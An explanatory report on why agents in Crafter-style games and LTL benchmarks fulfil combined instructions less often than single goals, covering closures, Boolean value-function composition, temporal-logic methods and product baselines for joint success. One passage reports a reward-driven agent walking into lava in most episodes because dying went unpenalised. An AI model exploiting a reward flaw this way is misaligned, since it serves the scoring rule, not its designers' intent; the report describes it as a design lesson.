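# Why instructions that combine several goals are harder for AI agents than single goals, and how benchmarks measure the gap

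## What a combined instruction is and what kind of agent receives it

Research on instruction following studies AI programs, called agents, that act on requests in ordinary language. An agent receives observations from an environment, such as a game, a web browser or a room with a robot arm, and chooses actions over many steps. Many requests name a single goal. A combined instruction, which researchers usually call compositional, asks for several goals, sets an order or a condition among them, or forbids something. Agents tend to fulfil combined instructions less often than the single goals inside them, and researchers have not settled where the extra difficulty arises.

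*CrafText Benchmark* (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) set in a small survival game. Its instructions include "Forge a sturdy pickaxe from stone" and "Craft a stone sword and eliminate all undead". The first has a single goal, and the word "sturdy" changes nothing because the game has only one kind of stone pickaxe. The second combines at least two goals, and "eliminate all undead" is vague.

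The source code of Crafter (Hafner, 2021), the game from which CrafText descends, requires the same materials for a stone pickaxe and a stone sword: one piece of wood and one of stone, used beside a table. Nearly everything that makes the sword instruction harder therefore comes after the "and". The agent has to find the undead, which in this game means zombies on grassland and skeletons in caves, then fight them and stay alive, all in the same run. The word "all" is also hard to interpret, because Crafter keeps creating creatures around the player and removing distant ones, as Matthews, Beukman and colleagues explain in *Craftax* (2024), so no amount of fighting leaves the world free of zombies for long. A sensible reader would probably settle for killing one of each kind, because the game records those two events.

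A combined instruction can also include a prohibition, as in "Craft a wooden pickaxe but avoid making a stone pickaxe", or set the order of the goals, as in "Craft a sword after gathering two stones".

### Observations, episodes and checkers

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) presents Crafter as a simplified, two-dimensional relative of the building game Minecraft. The agent lives on a 64-by-64 grid with forests, lakes and caves, and has to eat, drink, sleep, fend off monsters and make tools. At each step it picks one of 17 actions, such as moving in one of four directions, acting on whatever is in front of it, sleeping, placing an object or making a particular tool. If the agent lacks the materials for an action, the action has no effect but still uses up the step.

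An episode is one run through the game. It ends when the player's health reaches zero or after a set number of steps (10,000 in Crafter). Each episode has a new map, so memorising a route doesn't help.

The agent sees a small colour image of the area around the player, with the inventory underneath. The image extends four cells to the west and east and three to the north and south, so it covers 63 of the map's 4,096 cells. Because this view is incomplete (partial observability), the agent has to remember where it last saw a lake. Partial observability also makes it harder to track progress on a combined instruction. A finished sword stays visible in the inventory, but a dead skeleton leaves nothing there, and Hafner counts the tally of achievements among the information that the agent may not observe. An agent without memory therefore cannot tell from its screen whether it has already made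 half of the required kills.

A goal is a condition on the world, such as having a stone sword in the inventory. A checker is a program that tests whether the condition holds, using the full state of the environment, including parts hidden from the agent. In CrafText, a checker runs at every step, and the episode ends when the checker finds that the agent has succeeded, the agent dies or the steps run out. The task success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent fulfils the whole instruction. If the instruction is to make a stone sword and kill a skeleton, an episode in which the agent only makes the sword counts as a failure.

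Success rates are hard to interpret when players have no assigned task. Hafner recorded 100 such games by five expert players, who planted a sapling in 24 percent of them. A program choosing its actions at random planted one in 45 percent. The experts could obviously plant saplings, but they were doing other things. An instruction removes this ambiguity by specifying which events count.

Volovikova and colleagues write the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At time *t* the world is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>*. The agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, which includes the text of the instruction *I*, and picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>* according to a policy π(*a* | *o*), a rule that assigns a probability to each action given the observation. Behind the instruction stands a goal *g* that the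 agent never sees and has to recover from *I*. The best policy is the one that maximises the expected value of

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T, \qquad \text{where } r_t=R(s_t,a_t,g)$$

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t*, *R* is the rule that sets it from the state, the action and the goal, *T* is the last step, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. CrafText gives a reward of 1 for completing the instruction, plus the game's own achievement rewards divided by 50 to encourage exploration.

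In this formula, the reward depends on *g* and not on *I*. An agent that misreads the instruction and perfectly carries out the wrong goal therefore misses the completion reward, as does one that reads it correctly but dies on the way, and the score alone cannot distinguish these failures. The formula also discounts rewards that come later. With γ at 0.99, the value in these training runs, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of its full value, and one 500 steps away less than 0.01. An agent learning from reward therefore gets little signal at the start of a long instruction.

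### The achievement tree, and two neighbouring worlds

Crafter defines 22 achievements, events that the game can detect, such as drinking water, defeating a zombie or making an iron sword. It pays a reward of 1 for each the first time it occurs in an episode. Some achievements stand alone, while others have prerequisites, steps that must come first whether or not anyone mentions them. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) gives a short example: a wooden pickaxe requires collecting wood, placing a table and standing near it. The longest chain runs on from there to diamonds, with the costs that Hafner's code sets:

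| Achievement | Materials spent | What the agent needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | none | a tree in front of it |
| Place table | 2 wood | free ground |
| Make wooden pickaxe | 1 wood | a table nearby |
| Collect stone | none | a wooden pickaxe |
| Make stone pickaxe | 1 wood, 1 stone | a table nearby |
| Collect iron | none | a stone pickaxe |
| Make iron pickaxe | 1 wood, 1 coal, 1 iron | a table and a furnace nearby |
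| Collect diamond | none | an iron pickaxe |

"Forge a sturdy pickaxe from stone" takes four pieces of wood and one of stone, though the instruction never mentions wood. The agent must also be "nearby" a table, meaning in a neighbouring cell, so after it walks off to find stone, it must return to its table or use two more pieces of wood to build another.

Trained agents can now reliably complete most of the tasks in this tree. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained one for 100 billion steps. It made a stone pickaxe in none of the episodes logged at about one million steps, 21 percent at ten million, 93 percent at a hundred million and all of them by ten billion. By the end, it also made a stone sword and defeated a zombie in every episode, and defeated a skeleton in 97 percent. It remained unreliable only at collecting diamonds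 (42 percent) and eating a ripe plant (53 percent).

This agent has nearly mastered every component of the sword instruction, but it receives no instruction. It does whatever the game rewards, and if it kept playing, it would break a ban on stone pickaxes almost every time. To follow a combined instruction, an agent must have the necessary skills and also choose which ones to use.

Training on this scale depends on Craftax. Matthews and colleagues rewrote Crafter to run entirely on a graphics processor. Craftax-Classic keeps the original 22 achievements and runs about 250 times faster than Crafter. The main version, Craftax, adds dungeons, new creatures and more tools, and has 65 achievements. On a single machine, they measured at best about 406,000 steps per second in Craftax-Classic, 1,580 in Crafter and 133 in MineRL, a research interface to Minecraft. At those speeds, a billion steps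 take about 41 minutes in Craftax-Classic, a week in Crafter and 87 days in MineRL.

Minecraft is the richest of these worlds. It is three-dimensional and practically endless, but it runs slowly, so learning by trial and error takes a lot of computing time. All of them are open worlds, where the terrain is new in each episode and the player can pursue many goals by many routes.

### Three kinds of agent

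A trained policy is an agent that learned which actions to take, given its observations, in the environment itself. It learns either from demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In CrafText's simplest version, a small language model converts the instruction into a list of numbers, and the policy network receives those numbers together with features of the image. This agent has practiced the game extensively but has a limited understanding of language. It succeeded 85 percent of the time at "Make a line of 2 blocks using table", but only 33 percent at "Arrange a sequence of 2 blocks with the crafting platform", which means the same thing.

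The reward also shapes the agent's habits, sometimes in ways nobody intended. In tests by Naderi and colleagues, 69 percent of 10,000 episodes ended with the agent walking into lava. Losing health reduced the reward slightly, but dying in lava did not, and the agent had little left to gain once it had collected most achievements. Adding a penalty of 2 for dying stopped the behaviour.

In a language-model agent, a general language or multimodal model chooses the actions, usually without any training on the benchmark. It probably knows from its training text that skeletons are undead, but it lacks practice at the tasks. Volovikova and colleagues gave three open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters a text description of the surroundings, with coordinates, and had them choose actions. These models completed 15 to 21 percent of single achievements and 7 to 10 percent of combinations, while the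 better of the trained policies completed 78 to 87 percent of single achievements and 55 to 76 percent of combinations. The models are small by current standards, and the benchmark's designers expect better prompts to help, so the figures are weak evidence about the limits of the approach. They do show that these models fail most single achievements, even before goals are combined.

Robots increasingly use vision-language-action models. Such a model typically starts as a network trained on images and text from the internet. Engineers then train it on recorded robot movements to turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Like a language-model agent, it has a broad vocabulary, but like a trained policy, it depends on what its demonstrations covered. A robot's actions are also less reliable than those in Crafter, where an agent facing a tree gets its wood every time.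 A robot that has picked out the right cup can still miss the handle by a centimetre or knock over the next cup it needs.

### From words to actions in four stages

Following an instruction involves four stages. Reading identifies the goals, their order and any prohibitions. Grounding links the words to particular objects, places and states in the environment. Planning chooses the steps and their order, and execution carries them out. Papers often use "grounding" for the whole process of getting from words to a goal, as Volovikova and colleagues do. This report separates reading from grounding because an agent can understand a sentence's structure and still link a word to the wrong thing.

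In reading the sword instruction, the agent finds two demands joined by "and", with no order between them and nothing forbidden. In grounding, it connects "undead", a word absent from Crafter's list of achievements, to the zombies and skeletons on the map. In planning, it works out that the sword requires wood, a table, a wooden pickaxe and stone. It must also choose which demand to meet first. Making the sword first is better because, in Hafner's code, killing a zombie takes five blows with a bare hand but two with a stone sword, and killing a skeleton takes three with a bare hand but one with the sword. In execution, the agent makes the many single moves that remain, such as walking round a lake, turning to face a tree, dodging arrows and drinking in time.

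Mistakes at different stages can produce the same behavior. If the agent makes its sword, kills a zombie and never attacks a skeleton, it may have taken "all undead" to mean a single enemy, or failed to connect "undead" with skeletons. Or it may have put off going to the caves until it ran out of steps, or died on the way there.

Analysts impose this division, and some agents fit it better than others. For one of CrafText's trained agents, GPT-4 rewrites each instruction as a plan of at most five steps before the policy receives it. A researcher can read that plan and check whether it includes the skeletons. An end-to-end policy, a single network that maps images and text to actions, need not have a separate part that reads or plans.

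Even without a separate planner, the agent may have learned some of the rules a planner would use. Naderi and colleagues examined their agent's value function, which is learned alongside the policy and estimates how much reward is still to come. They took 3,483 moments just before the agent mined its first diamond of an episode and edited each one, removing the diamond, the iron pickaxe or both. In 95.6 percent of cases, the estimate was highest when both were present. For iron and the stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7 percent. The agent's designers never programmed in which pickaxe each material requires.

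The evidence is indirect, because the value function does not choose the actions and every tested moment came just before a success. The agent also received no instruction, so the experiment bears only on prerequisites. For an agent built this way, "planning failure" describes its behaviour, and it may have no internal planner to inspect or repair.

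## How goals combine and how fast the number of instructions grows

Goals combine in a few basic ways, which Crafter's achievements can illustrate. "Collect wood and drink water" requires all of its goals, in any order. "Make a wooden sword or a wooden pickaxe" requires any one of its goals. "Defeat a zombie, then eat a cow" sets an order, "Fight skeletons only if you hold a stone sword" sets a condition, and "Collect stone but never place it" adds a prohibition.

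These forms fail in different ways. With "and", the agent can usually recover from a delay, because a finished goal stays finished. The agent can't undo a broken prohibition, and nobody can confirm that it has obeyed one until the episode ends. An agent can satisfy "only if" by avoiding skeletons or standing still, so a benchmark needs to pair it with a positive goal. With order, a checker can reject a valid result. If an agent told to eat a cow after defeating a zombie eats one cow before the fight and another after it, most people would probably accept that, but a checker that looks only at the first time each achievement occurs would mark it as a failure.

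### Counting the combinations

Crafter's 22 achievements form 231 pairs and 1,540 triples. Each triple has six possible orders, which makes 9,240 ordered triples. If an instruction can name any number of achievements, each one is either included or left out, which gives 2<sup>22</sup> − 1 = 4,194,303 non-empty sets. If it can also forbid achievements, each one has three possible marks (do, avoid or ignore), and the count rises to 3<sup>22</sup>, about 31 billion. These counts exclude quantities, places and different wordings of the same request.

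Even an exceptionally long training run cannot cover every do-avoid-ignore combination. Naderi and colleagues trained for 100 billion steps, and the 10,000 test games they recorded averaged about 944 steps. At that length, the training would make roughly 106 million episodes, enough to practise every unordered set about 25 times but only about one in 300 of the do-avoid-ignore combinations. CrafText, which needs a checker and several wordings for every goal, has 496 goals, and Volovikova and colleagues reserve 203 of them for testing.

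### What prerequisites do to the count

Because many achievements have prerequisites, many of these combinations are impossible or redundant. An iron pickaxe has eight prerequisites, including a table, so "Make an iron pickaxe without placing a table" is impossible. "Make a wooden pickaxe and a stone pickaxe" is redundant because the agent needs a wooden pickaxe to mine the stone for a stone one.

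Under Crafter's rules, one goal is a prerequisite of the other in 60 of the 231 pairs. In those pairs, the agent must achieve the prerequisite first, so achieving both goals takes no more work than achieving the later one alone.

The same reasoning applies to larger sets. A set of named achievements together with everything they require is called a closure, and many different instructions have the same closure. Fourteen achievements either depend on collecting wood or are collecting wood itself, and the rules allow 144 combinations of them, counting the empty one. The three plant achievements form a chain (collect a sapling, plant it, eat the ripe plant), which allows four combinations. The remaining five (drinking, eating a cow, waking up after sleep, defeating a zombie and defeating a skeleton) have no prerequisites and allow 32. Multiplying these gives 18,432 closures, or 18,431 without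 the empty set. An instruction could therefore name any of four million sets, but these require only about 18,000 different sets of achievements.

Ruling out impossible instructions reduces the count by a smaller factor when instructions can also forbid achievements. Of the 31 billion ways to mark each achievement as required, forbidden or neither, about 2 billion (6 percent) are possible. The rest forbid something that one of their own goals requires. The 2 billion possible instructions are still about 19 times the number of episodes in that very long training run.

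Difficulty therefore depends more on the size of the closure than on the number of goals stated. "Collect wood, place a table, make a wooden pickaxe, collect stone and make a stone pickaxe" contains five goals and requires the agent to do five things. "Make an iron pickaxe and eat a ripe plant" contains only two goals but requires the agent to do twelve things. Volovikova and colleagues similarly sort CrafText's instructions into easy, medium and hard partly by the length of the hidden sequence of steps.

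The size of the closure is still only a rough guide to difficulty. A stone pickaxe and a stone sword share four prerequisites, so adding the sword to the pickaxe adds only one achievement, but the agent also has to find another piece of wood and another stone. Eating a ripe plant has a closure of three, against five for a stone pickaxe, yet the agent that Naderi and colleagues trained was far less reliable at eating the plant than at making the pickaxe. The plant needs time to ripen, and the closure size doesn't include waiting time.

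An agent will meet combinations of goals it has never practised, so it has to build its behaviour for a new instruction from parts it has already learned. Researchers have designed two families of agent to do this.

### Combining value functions with logic

One approach combines value functions, which estimate future reward. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) showed how an agent that has learned a few base tasks can solve any "and", "or" and "not" combination of them without further training.

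In one of their experiments, the agent moves around a two-dimensional world and picks up squares and circles in three colours. It learns two base tasks, collecting blue objects and collecting squares. Suppose the reward is −0.1 for each step, 2 for picking up the right object and −0.1 for picking up a wrong one. A blue circle is three steps away and a blue square is eight steps away. An ordinary value function for "collect something blue" gives the agent's position a value of 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, the value of going to the circle. Because the circle is nearer, the value function contains no information about the square, so it is of no use if someone then asks for a blue square.

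Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore train the agent on an extended value function, *Q*(*s*, *g*, *a*). It estimates the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and then heading for a particular goal *g*, with a large penalty for ending up at any other goal. This gives a separate value for each object:

| Object | Value for "blue" | Value for "square" | Blue and square (smaller value) | Blue or square (larger value) |
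|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle, 3 steps away | 1.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| Blue square, 8 steps away | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

For "blue and square", the agent takes the smaller of the two values for each object and then heads for the object with the highest result, which is the blue square. For "blue or square" it takes the larger value and goes to the circle. Negation needs two more functions, *Q<sub>U</sub>* for a task in which every goal counts as a success and *Q*<sub>∅</sub> for one in which none does:

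$$Q_{A\wedge B}=\min(Q_A,Q_B),\qquad Q_{A\vee B}=\max(Q_A,Q_B),\qquad Q_{\neg A}=(Q_U+Q_\varnothing)-Q_A$$

The number of tasks this covers grows extremely fast. With *n* base tasks, each goal has a label of *n* yes-or-no answers (is it blue, is it square), so there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible labels. A new task is a choice of which labels count as success, which gives 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup> tasks. Two base tasks give 16, three give 256 and five give more than 4 billion. In a grid world with 40 goals, the method needed seven base tasks, while an earlier method that could combine tasks only with "or" needed 40.

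The mathematics assumes that all the tasks share the same world, with the same actions and consequences, and that each action has a predictable result. The tasks may differ only in the rewards at the end, and for the full algebra those rewards must take just two values. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that breaking these assumptions did little harm in additional experiments. Learning an extended value function takes more experience than learning an ordinary one, because the agent has to learn how to reach every goal instead of only the nearest.

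A bigger limitation for combined instructions is that "and" here means one goal that satisfies both descriptions, such as an object that is blue and square. The episode ends as soon as the agent reaches a goal, so "collect something blue and collect something square" cannot mean collecting two objects one after the other. But "Craft a stone sword and eliminate all undead" requires several events in one episode. Treating every possible record of completed achievements as a separate goal would allow this, but Crafter would then have 18,432 goals to learn, which brings back the original problem.

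In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove that, when actions have predictable results, each goal's part of an extended value function can take only two forms, one for when reaching that goal counts as success and one for when it doesn't. They credit a 2022 paper by Nangue Tasse and colleagues with first noticing this. Two value functions, *Q<sub>U</sub>* and *Q*<sub>∅</sub>, therefore contain everything the agent needs, which makes the double exponential look less impressive. To solve a new task, the agent works out which goals count as success, then looks up the parts of *Q<sub>U</sub>* for those goals and the parts of *Q*<sub>∅</sub> for the rest.

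The additional base tasks are redundant. In grids of rooms with up to 16 goals, the two-function method reached the best behaviour sooner than the original method, and in the object-collecting world it reached about the same final score with less training overall. The result also explains why there are so many tasks. *n* labels distinguish 2<sup>*n*</sup> goals, and there are 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup> ways to choose a set of those goals. With the algebra, the agent doesn't have to practise combinations, but it still has to learn to reach every goal in the set.

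Taking the maximum of single-goal value functions can pick the wrong action when outcomes are random. Suppose one action takes the agent to room A or room B with equal probability, while another takes it to room A 80 percent of the time and otherwise fails. The second action is better for "reach A", but the first is certain to achieve "reach A or B". Each room's value function gives the first action only a 50 percent chance, so an agent that takes the maximum picks the second. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in the worst case every possible set of goals has a different best action, so no small collection of value functions can cover them all. When they made the agent slip at random in the 16-goal grid, both methods stayed close to the best possible score at low slip rates and fell further below it as slipping became more common. Crafter's creatures move at random, so this weakness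 would apply there too.

### Writing order and prohibitions as formulas

Researchers express order and lasting prohibitions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. Its basic symbols, such as "the agent is eating a cow now", are true or false at each step. Formulas combine these symbols using ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and → (implies), along with operators for time. F means something is true at some point from now on, G means it is always true from now on, and U ("until") means one thing stays true until another happens.

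| Instruction | Formula |
|---|---|
| Collect wood and drink water | F wood ∧ F water |
| Make a wooden sword or a wooden pickaxe | F sword ∨ F pickaxe |
| Defeat a zombie, then eat a cow | F (zombie ∧ F cow) |
| Fight skeletons only if you hold a stone sword | G (skeleton → sword) |
| Collect stone but never place it | F stone ∧ G ¬place |

An agent that eats a cow, defeats a zombie and then eats another cow satisfies the formula for the zombie and the cow. This settles the earlier question about order.

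Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, use the example of going to a red square and then a green one without touching blue. As a formula, this is F (red ∧ F green) ∧ G ¬blue. After every step, their program rewrites the formula to contain only what is left to do. When the agent reaches red, the formula becomes F green ∧ G ¬blue, and when it then reaches green, only G ¬blue remains.

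This creates a problem for training. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false. But "never touch blue" can't become true after any finite number of steps, because the agent might always touch blue later. An agent that does everything right would therefore never get its reward. Training tasks usually avoid this by giving the prohibition an end:

$$\neg\text{blue}\;\mathsf{U}\;\bigl(\text{red}\wedge(\neg\text{blue}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{green})\bigr)$$

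This means "avoid blue until you reach red, and then avoid blue until you reach green". The difficulty is general. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a 2026 survey, cites a proof by Yang and colleagues that reinforcement learning is intractable for almost all temporal-logic objectives under the logic's standard meaning. Researchers avoid this problem by restricting the formulas or giving later success less weight.

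### From formula to action

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) turns the formula into an automaton, a small diagram of states and transitions that tracks progress. The example needs four states: nothing done yet, red reached, finished and failed. In the first state, the agent's subgoal is to reach red while avoiding blue, and touching green changes nothing. Once it reaches red, the automaton moves to the second state, where the subgoal is to reach green while avoiding blue. Reaching green then finishes the task. If the agent touches blue before finishing, the automaton enters the failed state and cannot leave it.

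The automaton plans in a limited sense, but a trained policy picks each action from the observation and the list of remaining subgoals. Detectors then check which symbols are true, the automaton updates, and the cycle repeats. This gives the agent a memory of its progress, which a Crafter agent lacks when its only input is the screen.

If a formula contains "or", several paths lead to success. DeepLTL's value function estimates how well the policy would do on each, and the agent follows the path with the highest estimate. Jackermeier and Abate train the policy on random sequences of things to reach and avoid, rather than on complete formulas, starting with single subgoals and moving to longer sequences as it improves. A new formula then rearranges subgoals the policy has already trained on.

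### Tests on formulas the agent has never seen

Most of the evidence comes from two simple worlds. LetterWorld is a 7-by-7 grid in which 12 letters each appear twice. ZoneEnv is a walled plane where a simulated robot uses distance sensors to steer between eight coloured circles. Vaezipoor and colleagues drew tasks from two sets of formulas, one with over 970 million formulas that include prohibitions and the other with more than 5 × 10<sup>39</sup> formulas that have partly ordered goals, so most test formulas were new to the agent.

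On tasks with prohibitions, their agent averaged a reward of 0.98 out of 1 on formulas like those in training, and did just as well when they doubled the maximum length of the sequences from three to six. When they raised the number of parallel sequences from two to three, the reward fell to 0.57. Because failures cost a point, the agent must have succeeded between 57 and 79 percent of the time. Another agent read the formula but didn't rewrite it to keep track of what was left to do. It did far worse, averaging 0.32 on formulas like those in training and −0.35 with more parallel sequences.

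DeepLTL improved on these results. Jackermeier and Abate tested it on 16 complicated formulas that were not in its training, and it succeeded 97 to 100 percent of the time in LetterWorld and 90 to 98 percent in ZoneEnv. They also tested LetterWorld tasks with six subgoals, each with something to avoid, though the training tasks had no more than three. DeepLTL succeeded in 95 percent of episodes, compared with 13 percent for LTL2Action and 62 percent for GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that plans a path through the automaton and gives its policy one symbol at a time.

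A formula's apparent complexity is a poor guide to its difficulty. DeepLTL succeeded 98 percent of the time on a formula with 11 symbols and an automaton of 656 states, but only 82 percent of the time on a much shorter one that required the agent to avoid five letters until it reached a sixth, and then to reach a seventh. The five letters fill ten of the grid's 49 squares, so the agent has few safe routes. As with closures in Crafter, the difficulty comes more from what the agent must do in the environment than from the length of the instruction.

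These methods all let the policy see more than one subgoal ahead, except GCRL-LTL. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, argue that looking ahead does harm, because a long new sequence is unlike anything in training, while each subgoal on its own is familiar. Their agent, GenZ-LTL, sees only the current thing to reach and the current things to avoid. They compared it with four other methods, including RAD-embeddings, which gives the policy a summary of the whole automaton. In each world they used four formulas from the DeepLTL paper and four more complex ones of their own. The table gives average success rates:

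| Method | What the policy sees of the task | LetterWorld, DeepLTL's formulas | LetterWorld, harder formulas | ZoneEnv, DeepLTL's formulas | ZoneEnv, harder formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | all of the remaining formula | 62% | 24% | 57% | 12% |
| GCRL-LTL | one symbol | 87% | 65% | 88% | 70% |
| RAD-embeddings | summary of the automaton | 90% | 82% | 94% | 70% |
| DeepLTL | sequence of subgoals | 87% | 76% | 91% | 87% |
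| GenZ-LTL | current subgoal only | 98% | 95% | 99% | 98% |

GenZ-LTL's scores barely fell on the harder formulas, while every other method's dropped. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing one subgoal at a time, because GenZ-LTL differs in two other ways. It treats a prohibition as a hard constraint and separately estimates the worst violation still to come, whereas the other methods subtract a penalty from the reward. It also gets simplified observations that show where to go and what to avoid, without the colours or letters. The same method can also score differently depending on who tests it. DeepLTL averaged 87 percent on the LetterWorld formulas that Guo and colleagues borrowed, although Jackermeier and Abate had reported at least 97 percent on every formula they tried there.

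On the harder LetterWorld formulas, DeepLTL failed in 24 percent of episodes. It broke a prohibition in only about 1 percent of episodes, and in nearly all the other failures it ran out of time. Prohibitions caused more trouble when they lasted longer. Guo and colleagues also set endless tasks, such as repeatedly visiting certain zones while always avoiding others, and ran them for ten times the length of a training episode. On one of these tasks in ZoneEnv, DeepLTL broke the prohibition in 39 percent of runs and GenZ-LTL in 7 percent. A policy with a small chance of slipping at each step will break almost any prohibition that it has to obey for long enough.

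### Where the methods break

An agent that sees only its current subgoal can make choices that ruin a later one. Vaezipoor and colleagues built a small world with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Each room has a blue square, and one also has a red square while the other has a green one. The instruction is either "go to blue, then red" or "go to blue, then green". Both start with "go to blue", so an agent that sees only that subgoal has to guess which room to enter and succeeds half the time. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) has a similar test, in which the agent must pick up a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, and one-way conveyor belts lead into the rooms. An agent that treats the subgoals separately again succeeds at most 50 percent of the time, while one that encodes the whole task learns to choose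 correctly.

Researchers call this behaviour myopic, and it can lead an agent to break prohibitions as well as waste effort. In another ZoneEnv test, the agent could start with either a green or a yellow zone but had to avoid blue zones on the way, which made green the dangerous choice. GCRL-LTL chose green without accounting for the blue zones and succeeded in 9 percent of episodes. DeepLTL, which compares complete sequences including their prohibitions, usually chose yellow and succeeded in 80 percent.

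GenZ-LTL's strong results are probably due in part to the tasks. In LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, the agent can normally get from any place to any other, and reaching one target rarely stops it from reaching the next. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that committing to one subgoal at a time can make their agent miss a solution. Short-sighted choices do more harm in Crafter, where materials are limited and an agent can spend its only piece of iron on a sword when it needed a pickaxe.

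Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *Jaxolotl*, rebuilt six of these methods in one fast program so that differences in code would not distort the comparison. They found that the methods that can take the whole task into account do worse as the number of symbols grows, while those that cope better with many symbols are myopic and rely on assumptions about the specific environment. Newer designs try to combine both strengths. For example, *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) adds an attention mechanism so that the policy can consider future subgoals.

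The number of symbols matters because the things to reach and avoid are combinations of symbols. Guo and colleagues describe a simple encoding in which a subgoal over *n* symbols takes *n* + 2<sup>*n*</sup> yes-or-no entries. For Crafter's 22 achievements, that would be more than 4 million. GenZ-LTL's simplified observations avoid this growth, but only where the agent senses every symbol in the same way, as when one kind of sensor measures the distance to zones of each colour. A distance sensor would not detect an achievement such as "make a stone sword". Symbols with a continuous range, such as a target speed or distance, are harder still, because dividing the range into separate symbols "scales poorly", according to *PlatoLTL* (2026).

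The base skills also have to be reliable. When Jackermeier and Abate raised the number of coloured regions in a third test world from 8 to 20, success fell and results varied more between training runs. They suggest that some runs never learned to reach a particular region, which would make every formula containing that region fail. The skills in these experiments are also very simple, nearly always moving to a place or staying away from it. Even the robot-arm tasks in *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) leave out grasping and placing objects, because they are meant to test the logic.

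Finally, someone has to supply a correct formula and a detector for each symbol in it. Translating ordinary language into a formula is a separate problem, and a small mistake can give the agent the wrong task. For example, writing F cow ∧ F zombie for "Defeat a zombie, then eat a cow" loses the order. For some formulas the automaton is also too large to build, since in the worst case its size grows as a double exponential of the formula's length. Vaezipoor and colleagues assume that their detectors never make mistakes, which they describe as a common assumption in work on formal languages for reinforcement learning. If a detector reports red when the agent is standing on orange, the automaton moves on and the agent never goes back. Crafter can supply exact detectors for its 22 achievements, but a robot that has to wipe a table until it is clean needs a detector for "clean", which probably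 has to be a learned model that also makes errors.

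## The arithmetic of succeeding at several goals

Even with a correct formula and perfect detectors, an agent has to complete every goal in the same episode, and small failure rates multiply. Suppose an agent completes each of several goals 90 percent of the time when it receives that goal alone, and success at one goal has no bearing on success at another. Out of 100 episodes, it completes the first goal in 90, and the second in 90 percent of those, which leaves 81. A third goal leaves 73, a fourth 66 and a fifth 59. For *k* goals with single-goal success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>k</sub>*, the expected joint success rate is

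$$P_{\text{product}}=p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_k$$

This is the product baseline, the joint success to expect if the goals succeed independently and combining them adds no difficulty.

The composition gap is the difference between an agent's success rate on single goals and its success rate on their combination. If an agent completes each of three goals 90 percent of the time when given separately, but completes all three together in 60 percent of episodes, its raw gap is 30 percentage points. Multiplying the three single-goal rates gives a baseline of about 73 percent, which accounts for 17 of those points and leaves a gap of 13 points against the baseline.

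*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks should compare observed success with the product of the success rates on the individual goals before attributing failures to task length. In its example, a coding agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80 percent of the time. The expected success rate on all four is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41 percent, so a result near 41 percent needs no special explanation, but a result of 10 percent does. The paper expresses the gap as the natural logarithm of expected over observed success, here ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41. A ratio is useful when success is rare and a few percentage points are a large proportional loss, but it becomes unstable as either rate approaches zero.

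When every goal has the same success rate *p*, the joint rate is *p<sup>k</sup>*. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for *k* gives the number of goals at which success falls to *s*:

$$k=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5, this is 0.693/0.105, or about 6.6. The agent completes all of six goals 53 percent of the time, and all of seven goals 48 percent of the time. At *p* = 0.99 the answer is 69 goals, and at 0.999 it is 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that gains in reliability too small to notice on short tests can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model completes. The formula assumes that *p* stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake. When Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan to carry out, accuracy fell as the task went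 on, so *p* was not constant.

### Bounds that need no independence

The single-goal rates limit joint success even when the goals affect each other. With three goals at 90 percent, each goal fails in 10 of 100 episodes. If all the failures fall in the same 10 episodes, the agent completes everything in the other 90. If they never coincide, 30 episodes contain a failure and 70 succeed. Any other pattern gives something in between. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) states the general rule, for a model that has to retrieve several facts from its prompt:

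$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)\Bigr)\;\le\;P(\text{all succeed})\;\le\;\min_i\,p_i$$

If combining goals does not change how often the agent achieves each one, its joint success rate is at most the lowest single-goal success rate and at least 1 minus the sum of the single-goal failure rates. If the agent completes all three goals in only 60 percent of episodes, the result is below the lower bound. No pattern of overlapping failures can explain it, so the agent must have achieved at least one goal less often in combination than alone. This inference holds only if the goals, starting states and step limits are otherwise the same, and if there are enough episodes to rule out chance. In the example of the four repairs, the lower bound is 20 percent, so a result of 10 percent would show that combining the repairs had made at least one of them harder.

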